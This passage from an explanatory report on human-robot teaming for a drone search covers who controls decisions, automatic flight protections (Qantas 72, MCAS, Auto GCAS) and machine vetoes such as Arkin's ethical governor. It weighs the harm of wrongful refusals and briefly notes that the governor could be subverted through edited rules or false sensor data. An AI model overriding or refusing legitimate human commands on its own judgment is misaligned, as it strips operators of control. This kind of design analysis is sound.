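4. Divide the review time by the difference between the ceiling and the utilization from step 1.

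In symbols,

shortest interval = r / (c − u)

where r is the review time, c is the ceiling and u is the utilization from other tasks.

Suppose the operator at the map is busy with other tasks for 55% of the busiest ten minutes and takes 20 seconds to review a plan. To keep the operator's total busy time at or below 70%, the shortest interval between prompts is 20 / (0.70 − 0.55), or about 133 seconds. The designer might start with a prompt every two and a half minutes.

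The review time should be measured in the team's own exercises. Hart's figures imply that each prompted review took only about 7 or 8 seconds, since 16 extra prompts in four hours added about two minutes of required work. But operators in those missions had very few tasks to compare, and a plan for six drones in a damaged town would probably take longer to review.

The result is very sensitive to the operator's other work:

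| Utilization from other tasks | Shortest interval with a 20-second review |
|---|---|
| 40% | 67 seconds |
| 55% | 133 seconds |
| 65% | 400 seconds |

When other work reaches 70%, the formula leaves no time for prompts. The planner should then hold back routine proposals and interrupt only for events designers have marked as urgent.

A ceiling of 70% may be too high if the same operator also answers help requests. By the queueing formula used earlier for those requests, at that ceiling a robot would wait an average of 93 seconds for the operator to start on a 40-second answer. Lowering the ceiling to 60% would cut the average wait to 60 seconds but raise the shortest interval between prompts from 133 to 400 seconds.

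The formula gives only a lower limit. To test whether a longer interval would be better, designers can replay exercises with prompts at two or three times the calculated interval and measure how long new tasks wait for approval. They should also count the reviews that operators start themselves. If the operator in the example opened the planning display unprompted for 20 seconds every five minutes, utilization from other tasks would rise from 55% to nearly 62%, and the shortest interval would rise to 240 seconds.

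## Settling conflicts over who is in control

Even when prompts arrive at sensible intervals, two parties can still claim the same decision. In the earthquake search, a conflict could involve:

- an operator and a robot, if the operator steers drone 5 towards a window and its software switches it back to its own route
- two operators, if one sends drone 5 to the school while the other is flying it around the flats
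- one person's decision and the team's plan, if an operator orders drone 2 to the bridge and the planner predicts that nobody will then search the school before dark

Mavridou and colleagues warn that unclear authority during shared tasks contributes to coordination failures and safety incidents. They want teams to specify who stabilises the situation after a failure, who diagnoses it and who decides what happens next. When drone 4 fails, for example, drone 5 could hold its position while one operator looks for the cause and the other chooses a replacement. Parties can also claim the same decision when nothing has failed.

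### A robot that could take back control

Hardin and Goodrich found advantages in letting both supervisors and robots change autonomy levels. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested this with a single ground robot. Both the operator and the software could switch the robot between two levels, being steered remotely and driving itself to a goal.

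The software decided when to switch by comparing the robot's progress with an ideal. A navigation program, working from a map without obstacles or sensor noise, continually calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error, e, was the gap between this speed and the actual one, up to a maximum of 0.1 metres a second. To avoid reacting to brief errors, the software used a running average:

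new E = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old E

When E reached about 0.07 metres a second, the software switched to the other level. A robot that stopped suddenly would reach this threshold after about 20 updates. The software never switched while the robot was reversing, because its driver was probably getting it out of a corner.

To set the threshold, the researchers replayed an earlier experiment in which only operators could switch levels, and chose the settings that best reproduced when they had switched. Like the trigger in the swarm study by Nam and colleagues, the rule detected poor progress without estimating whether the other level would do better.

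| Who could switch | Driving time | Switches per run | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot: operator only | 419 seconds | 10.4 | 44 |
| Simulated robot: software only | 392 seconds | 3.1 | 29 |
| Simulated robot: both | 374 seconds | 13.6 | 33 |
| Physical robot: nobody (remote steering) | 366 seconds | None | 39 |
| Physical robot: operator only | 328 seconds | 9.1 | 26 |
| Physical robot: both | 350 seconds | 15.1 | 30 |

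In the simulation, 16 people drove a robot through an arena and back. Sensor noise hampered the robot in one area, and in another the operator had to compare drawings of rotated objects. People drove fastest when both they and the software could switch who was in control. They also finished comparing the drawings in 34.5 seconds, compared with 40 seconds when only the operator could switch.

Practice may explain part of this gain, because the operator-only results came from the same people in the same arena seven months earlier. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, so it had few chances to save 45 seconds directly. It may have helped by letting people stop worrying about the robot. One participant said that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful."

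In the physical robot experiment, the researchers varied the order of the schemes to balance out practice effects. Twelve people searched three areas of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing victims. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway. This time, shared switching was not significantly faster than either alternative, but operator-only switching clearly beat remote steering.

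Chiou and colleagues blame a struggle for control. The software's goal was the centre of each room, but some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others had to manoeuvre past the box. The software treated both as poor progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operators then switched back, which could restart the cycle. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but felt it restricted their driving.

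The switch counts fit this account. Runs had six more switches when people and software could both switch than when only people could. The software made 3.4 of these, so people must have made about 2.6 more themselves. Runs with more software switches also took longer, but either the struggle could have slowed people down or slow drivers could have triggered more switches. The researchers didn't measure how much time the struggle added.

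### Why a short pause was not enough

After every switch, the software restarted its average and could not switch again for a couple of seconds. This pause didn't prevent the struggle for control, because the operator's reason for steering lasted longer.

Suppose an operator needs 40 seconds to look through a window with drone 5. If the software pauses for two seconds after each switch and then takes five seconds to reach its threshold, it will interrupt five times. A 60-second pause would allow only one interruption. But if the operator then left to help drone 2, drone 5 could hover for up to a minute before its software took over.

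Chiou and colleagues propose giving the software more context instead. If it could predict where the operator was heading, it could treat the hazard sign as a new goal, and its taking over would be easier to justify if it could detect that the operator was busy with something else. They also suggest explaining each switch to the operator and letting either side refuse a handover, since some disagreements will remain however good the predictions are. They didn't test these remedies.

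### When a person's order doesn't fit the plan

RIAACT deals with disagreements between a person and a whole team of software agents. Schurr and colleagues developed it after their fire-engine experiments, in which human commands sometimes made the team perform worse. They concluded that a team should not blindly accept or reject a person's orders.

In RIAACT, either the human or the agents control a decision, and whichever side has control can make the decision or transfer control to the other. If nobody objects to the decision, the team executes it. If the human disagrees with the agents' decision, or the agents predict that the human's decision will substantially harm the team's results, the team can try to resolve the dispute or execute the decision anyway.

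Each action takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team gets no reward after the deadline. In outline, the expected value of being in state s with t seconds left is

V(s, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′) × ∫₀ᵗ d(x) × [R + V(s′, t − x)] dx

The sum is over the states s′ that action a may lead to, each with probability P(s′). The action takes x seconds with probability density d(x), and R is any reward for reaching the new state. Earlier models divided time into steps. Long steps could miss the right moment to act, while short ones produced too many states to calculate. RIAACT avoids this by storing the value of each state as a continuous function of time.

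If executing a decision takes almost no time, the calculation for a dispute reduces to a simple test. The team should try to resolve it only if

chance of resolving it in time > value of the disputed decision / value after resolution

In the article's example, the agents' decision saves five buildings if the human disputes it and six after the dispute is resolved, so the chance of resolving it in time must exceed 5/6, or 83%. Resolution takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. The simple test therefore requires about 14 seconds before the deadline, close to the 14.8 seconds from the full model. For a human decision, the values should be six buildings if the dispute is unresolved and 7.5 after resolution, but the article's text appears to swap them, which would make resolution pointless.

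Under the same model, the human should keep the decision while more than 3.6 seconds remain. After that, the agents should take over because they decide faster, though less well on average.

RIAACT has no action for breaking off an attempt to resolve a dispute, so a team can give up only by not starting one. This makes the test for starting an attempt strict. If a drone team could abandon an attempt and execute the original order just before the deadline, it could make attempts with a much lower chance of success, provided that the delay itself did no harm.

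Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT with six fire engines and a simulated human whose order the agents disputed. They assumed that half the disputes detected were worth raising. The deadline was 8.7 seconds away, and the average time to resolve a dispute ranged from 3 to 12 seconds. Over 50 runs per setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the order, though its advantage shrank as disputes took longer to resolve.

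The result for the slowest resolutions is puzzling. The researchers report a significant advantage, although with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of two, an attempt would finish before the deadline only about one time in 20. The experiment also didn't include a real argument, because RIAACT doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts.

RIAACT also prevents several agents from raising the same dispute. When one agent detects a problem, the whole team commits to a single attempt to resolve it, so an operator would get one objection about the bridge instead of six.

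Like Strenzke and Schulte's helicopter software, the agents may still object to a good order. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) treats the broader questions as open: when a team can execute a proposed division of tasks, when it should revise the proposal or return it to the supervisor, and how authority should shift as conditions change.

### Two operators and one robot

In the eight-robot experiment by Patel and Pinciroli, a robot followed whichever student had commanded it last. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026), in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*, prevent conflicting commands with control leases. A lease gives one operator temporary, exclusive use of one robot, while colleagues can still use the others.

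Operators wear headsets that show a miniature map of the robots' surroundings. An operator acquires a lease on a robot by opening its control panel, giving it a task or steering it. All operators have equal priority, so the first to use the robot keeps it. Once the holder has no panel open, has no task in progress and isn't steering, the lease becomes stale and another operator can take it. Each operator sees free robots in white, their own in green and those held by colleagues in red. The interface blocks commands to red robots.

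Eighteen pairs each used three simulated robots to look for ten tags in an office and a hospital, with ten minutes in each. In one trial, the partners shared a room, saw the map in the same place and could talk. In the other, they worked in separate rooms and could not talk. The leases prevented conflicting commands in both trials.

Pairs found about four tags whether they worked together or apart (3.9 and 4.2, p = 0.63). When together, they rated collaboration higher (5.3 compared with 4.1) and found handovers easier. They did not differ significantly in how clear they found it who controlled each robot, which suggests that the colours made this clear without conversation.

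The study doesn't show how much the leases helped, because every trial used them. It also can't separate the benefit of a shared map from the benefit of talking. For a drone team, the main risk is probably that an operator forgets to close a panel. Since an open panel counts as use, the operator could keep a colleague away from drone 5 without doing anything with it. Leases also don't stop two operators from sending different drones to the same building.

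### Agreements made in advance

Teams can settle some conflicts before they arise. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, describe such agreements using six concepts. An agreement for drone 5 might look like this:

| Concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Debtor, who owes something | Drone 5 |
| Creditor, to whom the debtor owes it | The operator at the camera feeds |
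| Antecedent, the condition that activates the agreement | The operator is steering near a window |
| Consequent, what the debtor must then do | Leave its autonomy level unchanged |
| Lifespan | Until the search of the flats ends |
| Acceptance | The operator and the drone's software have both accepted |

This resembles a KAoS policy. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) notes that agreements are similar to policies, and divides agreements into obligations and prohibitions. In one example, a ground robot must notify a human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target. Agreements can also specify the current plan, the division of tasks or how closely a person is involved.

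An agreement records the creditor, who is entitled to the promised behaviour, and whether the parties have accepted it. Mioch and colleagues tested their framework in TRADR, a disaster-response project, and report that the robot adapted as they wanted. This result shows that the framework can work, but not that it leads to fewer conflicts than ordinary rules.

The agreement in the table would have stopped the software from interrupting an operator at a window, but not from interrupting one who was manoeuvring past an unexpected box. A broader condition, such as "whenever the operator is steering", would cover both cases but would also stop the software from helping an operator who was stuck.

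### Negotiating during the task

The parties can discuss an unforeseen disagreement when it arises. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a household robot that negotiates in speech over who does each step of a job. Either side can make or refuse a proposal.

MICoBot compares two costs for each step:

- cost if the robot does it = expected time, including time lost to failures
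- cost if the person does it = α × expected time / p

The factor α weights human time more heavily than robot time, and p is a language model's estimate, based on the conversation so far, of the chance that the person will agree to help. Suppose a step would take the robot 60 seconds and the person 20, and α is 2. If p is 0.5, the person's adjusted time is 80 seconds, so the robot does the step itself. If the person sounds more willing and p rises to 0.9, the adjusted time falls to about 44 seconds and the robot asks for help.

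When the person asks for a particular division of work, MICoBot turns the request into a constraint on the plan. If no plan satisfies every constraint, it drops the most recent one and explains what the robot can't do. Dropping the most recent constraint first could be a bad rule for an earthquake search, where the latest instruction may be based on the newest information.

Eighteen people worked with the robot on tasks such as assembling a toy car. MICoBot completed 78% of the tasks, compared with 28% for a language model that allocated the steps by itself. Much of this gain probably came from better estimates of the robot's abilities, since the language model often gave the robot steps it couldn't perform. People also did more of the work with MICoBot, 40% of the steps instead of 18%.

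Simulations give better evidence about the dialogue. The system did much worse when only the human could start a discussion, because the robot then couldn't ask for help, but only slightly worse when only the robot could start one.

In one negotiation, the robot asked a participant to open a package with scissors, and the participant told it to fetch the scissors and open the package itself. The robot offered to bring the scissors but said it couldn't use them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting. In another negotiation, which failed, a participant wanted the robot to lift a toy car so that the tissue paper underneath could be straightened, but the robot kept asking for help with the lid and ribbons. Yu and colleagues explain that MICoBot couldn't act on such detailed feedback and had misidentified the step the participant meant.

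### Rules a designer can choose from

| Rule | How it settles a conflict | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The higher-ranked party always wins | A bad order goes through because the party that noticed the problem ranks lower |
| Lease | Whoever is using the robot keeps it | An inactive holder blocks others, or operators give different robots the same job |
| Minimum time between switches | Nobody can reverse a switch until the time is up, or only the software has to wait | If it's too short, the struggle resumes. If it's too long, a robot may stay at the wrong level |
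| Agreement in advance | Each party does what it has accepted | The situation isn't covered, or has changed since the parties agreed |
| Dialogue | The parties discuss who should act | The deadline passes while they talk, or they misunderstand each other |

A drone team could combine several of these methods. For steering, a lease could apply to software as well as people. Drone 5's software could not change its autonomy level while an operator was moving the controls, but it could take over once the controls had been still for several seconds. In the university building, this would have kept the software from interrupting an operator who was driving up to a sign, but let it take over when the operator stopped to do something else.

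Disputes about the plan usually leave more time for dialogue. The planner could state its objection once and use RIAACT's test to decide whether there was time for an answer. If the operator did not reply by the last safe moment, the original order would stand unless the planner had a veto.

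## Letting the machine refuse or override a command

A designer can also settle a conflict by giving the software a veto. Some vetoes need very little judgement. For example, a drone can cap its own bank angle using only its motion sensors. Refusing an order because it is illegal would take more judgement, since the drone would need to know who is on the ground and how the law protects them.

| What the software does | Example for drone 5 | What it has to know |
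|---|---|---|
| Limits a control input | Won't bank steeply enough to fall out of the air | Its own speed and attitude |
| Takes over briefly | Climbs away from a wall, then returns control | Also the shape of the obstacle and how fast the drone can turn |
| Refuses a place | Won't enter the hospital's airspace | Its position, and whether the ban still applies |
| Refuses an act on legal or moral grounds | Won't drop a supply crate onto a crowd | Who is below, how much harm the act would do and what could justify it |

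KAoS policies also restrict robots' own choices, but a veto over a person's command is harder to design because the person may have information the software lacks. Crewed aircraft have the longest record of such vetoes.

### Limits on a pilot's controls

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and move the control surfaces with electrical signals. Envelope protection keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Airbus (2023) dates the full use of envelope protection on its airliners to the A320 of 1988.

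SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, gives the limits for the Airbus A330:

- The nose can rise no more than 30° above the horizon or drop more than 15° below it.
- The aircraft can bank to 67° while the pilot holds the stick hard over, and rolls back to 33° if the pilot lets go.
- The angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, can't exceed a set maximum even with the stick fully back. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses lift.
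- Above the maximum speed, the computers raise the nose.
- The computers also keep the load on the structure within limits.

All these limits apply in "normal law", the usual set of rules for turning stick movements into control movements. After certain failures, the computers revert to "alternate law", which drops some protections. After further failures, they revert to "direct law", which has none.

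Pilots can deliberately use a hard limit. Airbus (2023) tells pilots who must suddenly avoid the ground or another aircraft to pull the stick fully back and rely on the protection. But if a stall warning sounds, they must start stall recovery immediately, because the aircraft may have reverted to a control law without that protection. The correct response therefore depends on which law is active, and a pilot who has lost track of it could stall the aircraft by following the first instruction.

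Boeing chose a softer limit for its 777. As the pilot approaches the edge of the flight envelope, the controls become harder to move and the aircraft gives warnings. A pilot who pushes hard enough can still go past the limit, an ability that "is not precluded" under the design philosophy quoted by SKYbrary.

A hard limit protects against a panicking pilot, while a soft one lets the pilot exceed it in a situation the designers didn't foresee. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. It also can't be used to choose between hard and soft limits, since Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft.

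### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its computers pushed the nose down twice to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

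The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack, and only one was faulty. Its readings were mostly correct, with brief spikes to 50.6° when the true angle was about 2°. The full report by the ATSB explains how the spikes got through:

1. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
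3. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

The computers didn't reject unit 1 for a spike shorter than one second. A second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, so they averaged 50.6° with 2.3° and got about 26°. They then moved the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft, by 10° to bring the nose down. Stall protection supplied 4° of this movement, and a related correction for high speed supplied the other 6°.

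In the first dive, the captain pulled back on the stick at once, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds, and the aircraft lost 690 feet. In the second, the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

Using the median throughout would have prevented the dives, because the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°. Airbus had sensibly avoided it because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even though sensor 1 was correct.

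The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. One case in that time is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range that certification rules allowed for a failure this severe. Airbus still redesigned the calculation. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any single unit can't affect the new version.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

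The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The software relied on one sensor, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), which covered the Indonesian investigation. On October 28, 2018, engineers replaced that sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that was off by 21°, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely but didn't mention using the switch in their fault report.

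The following morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. When the flaps had fully retracted, automatic trim moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. Five seconds of electric trim in the other direction recovered less than half of that movement. MCAS activated repeatedly while the crew dealt with several alerts and calls from air traffic control. They did not recognise that the stabiliser was the problem, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

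The pilots therefore had a way to override MCAS, and the previous crew had used it. But neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, so they would have had to work out the remedy from its symptoms. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the official report listed nine contributing factors, so the missing information was only part of the cause.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also after false angle-of-attack data. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that something, most likely a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane. The board also disputed the Ethiopian investigators' finding that documentation was missing, because Boeing had sent information on MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. If the board is right, telling operators about an override isn't enough to make it reliable in an emergency.

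AirlineRatings reports that after the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors, activate only once in response to wrong sensor information, and have a limit on how far it can act. The last two changes let the pilot overcome the software even if the sensor comparison fails. A drone's collision software could follow the same rules. If drone 5 backed away from a wall that wasn't there, the operator could steer it forward again without the software making it retreat a second time.

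### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes full control for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or busy with something else. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

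Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, don't impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because pilots of low-flying fighters would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The software therefore intervenes only when almost any pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so.

The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It intervenes only when the path no longer clears the ground by a set margin, rolling the wings level and pulling up hard.

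For a dive towards flat ground, a simplified version of the trigger height is

h = v × sin γ × t + R × (1 − cos γ) + m

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time needed to roll level and m the safety margin. R is the radius of the pull-up, roughly v² / ((n − 1) × g), for a pull of n times gravity. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30° and 200 metres a second, needs one second to roll level, pulls up at five times gravity and has a margin of 30 metres. It drops 100 metres while rolling and about 137 during the pull-up, so the recovery must begin at 267 metres. At 400 metres, the pilot still has 1.3 seconds to act first. In a 60° dive at the same speed, the recovery must begin at about 710 metres.

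No fixed minimum height would work as well, because 267 metres would be too low for the steeper dive and 710 metres would interrupt a lot of ordinary low flying.

The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in tests that ended in 2010. The true failure rate under test conditions was therefore probably below 0.2%. The tests don't show how often the system would pull up when it shouldn't.

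The Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. F-16s still used it in 2026, as the Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

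Any count of lives saved depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but that guess is unusually reliable here because the system acts only when the pilot has hardly any time left to recover. Older forecasts were more ambitious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projected that this system and a related one for mid-air collisions would save 25 pilots and 34 aircraft over 15 years.

### Refusing to enter a place

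A machine can enforce a ban on an area by checking its position against a boundary, without predicting a crash. Judging whether the ban fits the situation is harder. For example, a rule that keeps drones away from a hospital also blocks a drone that the hospital has asked to deliver blood.

DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, has moved away from refusals. Until January 2025, software on its drones in the United States blocked flights in certain restricted zones unless the operator obtained an unlock. DJI then replaced these blocks with warnings that operators can dismiss. Like Boeing's stiffening controls, a warning leaves the final decision to a person. This helps rescue crews who have permission to fly, but it does not stop an operator who ignores the warning.

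For the earthquake mission, a warning is probably enough around a school that another drone is searching. Around the hospital, where a mistake could bring down a helicopter, the drones could refuse commands to fly there until both operators agreed to lift the ban.

### An ethical governor for armed drones

The most ambitious veto is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) is the final report of the US Army project that funded the work.

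The governor considers an attack only if the robot has authorisation for lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. It then works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The robot must have identified the target with a certainty above a threshold set before the mission.
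2. It retrieves the active rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the mission's rules of engagement, while obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement.
3. It checks every prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks the obligations. If none requires an attack, it also blocks it.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would do an acceptable amount of harm to civilians and buildings. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
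6. When it blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the operator and to the robot's planner, and the robot continues its mission.

With F₁, F₂ and so on for the prohibitions and O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations, the robot may fire only if

not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and the harm is proportionate

The absence of a prohibition is therefore not enough. If the rules say nothing about a target, the robot holds fire.

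Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone with four missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. In the first case, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The drone had identified them and they were inside a kill zone, so its attack software proposed to fire. But the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack at step 3.

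In the second case, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack outright, and the rules of engagement required one. The group had rated the military necessity of targets in this area at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which allowed only low collateral damage. The governor rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the flats. It permitted the attack after finding a release point that spared both, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

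This case shows a weakness in the search, which tries the most effective weapon first and considers a weaker one only if no release point for the first is acceptable. In the demonstration's invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within about 600 metres. The missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 6 metres. Because the bomb had an acceptable release point, the governor minimised the harm from the bomb without checking whether missiles could destroy the target and spare the taxi.

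An operator can override the governor by switching individual rules on or off, since the governor ignores inactive rules. Changing the stored laws of war requires two-key permission, like launching a nuclear missile. Because a switch applies across the whole mission area, an operator who turned off the landmark rule to permit one attack would also remove its protection from every other cemetery there until someone turned it back on.

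### Objections to the governor

One objection is that a robot can't establish the facts its rules depend on. A map can show a cemetery, but a robot often can't tell from the air whether a person is a soldier, a mourner or someone trying to surrender. Arkin's group acknowledges that accurate identification is a major assumption of the research and expects it to become possible eventually. Until then, under the group's approach, a robot must hold fire when its certainty is below the threshold, and it can move to get a better view. It can also take risks that a soldier might not, because it has no right of self-defence and civilians' lives should take priority over its survival.

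This reply works when the robot is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong. The computers on Qantas Flight 72 registered no uncertainty about an angle of 26°, so a certainty threshold would not have stopped them.

Another objection is that an operator may come to treat a command as approved because the governor has not blocked it, so that nobody feels responsible for the taxi. Arkin's design includes a "responsibility advisor", which uses the written explanation attached to each rule, and it requires a person to accept responsibility before any attack. This should make it easier to establish afterwards who authorised what. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it would also make operators think harder beforehand, because the two demonstrations had no operators.

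Someone could also subvert the governor by editing the obligations so that the robot must attack a new group of people, or by feeding it false sensor data without changing any rules. Two-key permission protects only the laws of war and leaves open how to protect the mission's own rules, which tell the robot when to fire. An enemy who knew the rules could also shelter in cemeteries, though human soldiers who obey the same laws face the same problem.

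Some current drone systems, such as the one by Merritt and colleagues, give the human the veto instead. The two arrangements can be combined, so that an attack or any other serious act needs approval from both the human and the machine.

### Robots that give their reasons

A refusal is more useful if the person can respond to it. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a mechanism at Tufts University that lets a robot reject a spoken order and explain why. As IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains, it draws on a concept from linguistics called felicity conditions, which must hold before a request makes sense to the person receiving it. The robot asks itself five questions, shown here for an order to drone 5 to land on a roof:

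| Question | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|
| Do I know how to do it? | The drone has no landing program for sloping roofs |
| Am I able to do it? | A leg is broken |
| Can I do it now, given my other goals? | It is carrying medicine to the clinic |
| Does this person have the right to ask? | The order came from a bystander |
| Is it permissible? | The roof could collapse onto people below |

Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes a demonstration in which a person told a small robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and at the next order it walked off the edge into the person's arms.

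Because the robot explained why it refused, the person knew which fact was missing and supplied it. If the robot had refused without a reason, the person could only have repeated the order or looked for an off switch. The Lion Air pilots had many warnings, but none named MCAS. A short message that MCAS was lowering the nose because of one sensor might have led them to the cut-out switch.

But the robot accepted the promise with no way to check it. That is reasonable when only the robot is at risk. If an operator tells drone 5 that nobody is under the roof and is wrong, someone could die, so the drone should probably ask for a second source, such as another drone's camera.

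In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later focused on orders that break moral or social norms, and treated when to refuse and how to refuse as separate problems. Refusals on these grounds should make up a larger share of all refusals as robots become able to carry out more orders. For operators with several robots, the explanation should also be short, because such displays added to operators' workload in the US Army experiment.

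### When a veto does more good than harm

Every veto stops some bad commands and blocks some good ones. Let b be the share of commands that are bad, h the share of bad commands that the veto stops, and f the share of good commands that it blocks. If a bad command does harm B and blocking a good one costs G, the veto is worthwhile when

b × h × B > (1 − b) × f × G

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 200 commands to the search drones is bad, and that the veto stops 90% of bad commands and blocks 2% of good ones. In 1,000 commands, it stops 4.5 of the 5 bad ones and blocks about 20 of the 995 good ones. The veto therefore prevents more harm than it causes only if carrying out a bad command does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

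The table sets the harm of a bad command, such as a crash, at 100.

| Situation | Harm prevented per 1,000 commands | Harm caused per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked command means a short delay (G = 1) | 450 | 20 |
| A blocked command may leave a survivor unfound (G = 50) | 450 | 995 |
| The same, but the operator can override the veto | 360 | 117 |

The last row assumes that operators override 90% of the wrong refusals, with a delay penalty of 1 for each, and 20% of the correct ones. With these figures, letting operators override the machine's veto changes it from harmful to useful.

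Only 18% of the refusals in this example are right, because bad commands are rare. Operators who keep seeing wrong refusals may start overriding refusals out of habit. If they overrode 90% of refusals, right or wrong, the veto would prevent 45 units of harm but still cause 117.

The best remedy is usually to block fewer good commands, even if that means acting later. If the veto blocked only one good command in 1,000 and still stopped 90% of the bad ones, 82% of its refusals would be right. Even with no override and 50 units of harm from each good command blocked, the veto would cause only 50 units of harm in total. Auto GCAS rarely interferes because it waits until the last moment to act. A drone can also wait before blocking a command that would fly it into a wall, but it can't wait to block a forbidden crate drop, because a released crate can't be recovered.

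A veto that moves the machine can also do harm when nobody has given a bad command. If each command has a probability q of triggering a false takeover, and each false takeover does harm A, the right-hand side of the test gains the term q × A. For example, if one command in 10,000 triggers a false takeover that does 500 units of harm, this adds 50 units per 1,000 commands. In this respect, refusing to move is usually safer than moving, if the drone has enough battery to wait.

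Average rates also don't show that sensor faults cause errors to cluster. A veto that blocks 2% of good commands over a year may block none for months and then, when a position sensor fails, all of them for an hour. If the six drones share a faulty map, the veto could ground the whole team at once. The operators would then need a way to suspend that veto across the team without also switching off collision avoidance.

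## Keeping operators aware of each robot's mode

Suspending a veto changes how every drone will respond to its next command, and the operators have to remember that they suspended it. They also have to keep track of any other change of autonomy level, including those the software makes itself. An operator who misses a change is wrong about which mode the drone is in, which is called mode confusion, and may then face an automation surprise, when the drone does something the operator didn't expect. Airline pilots had both problems long before drone operators did, so most of the evidence comes from cockpits.

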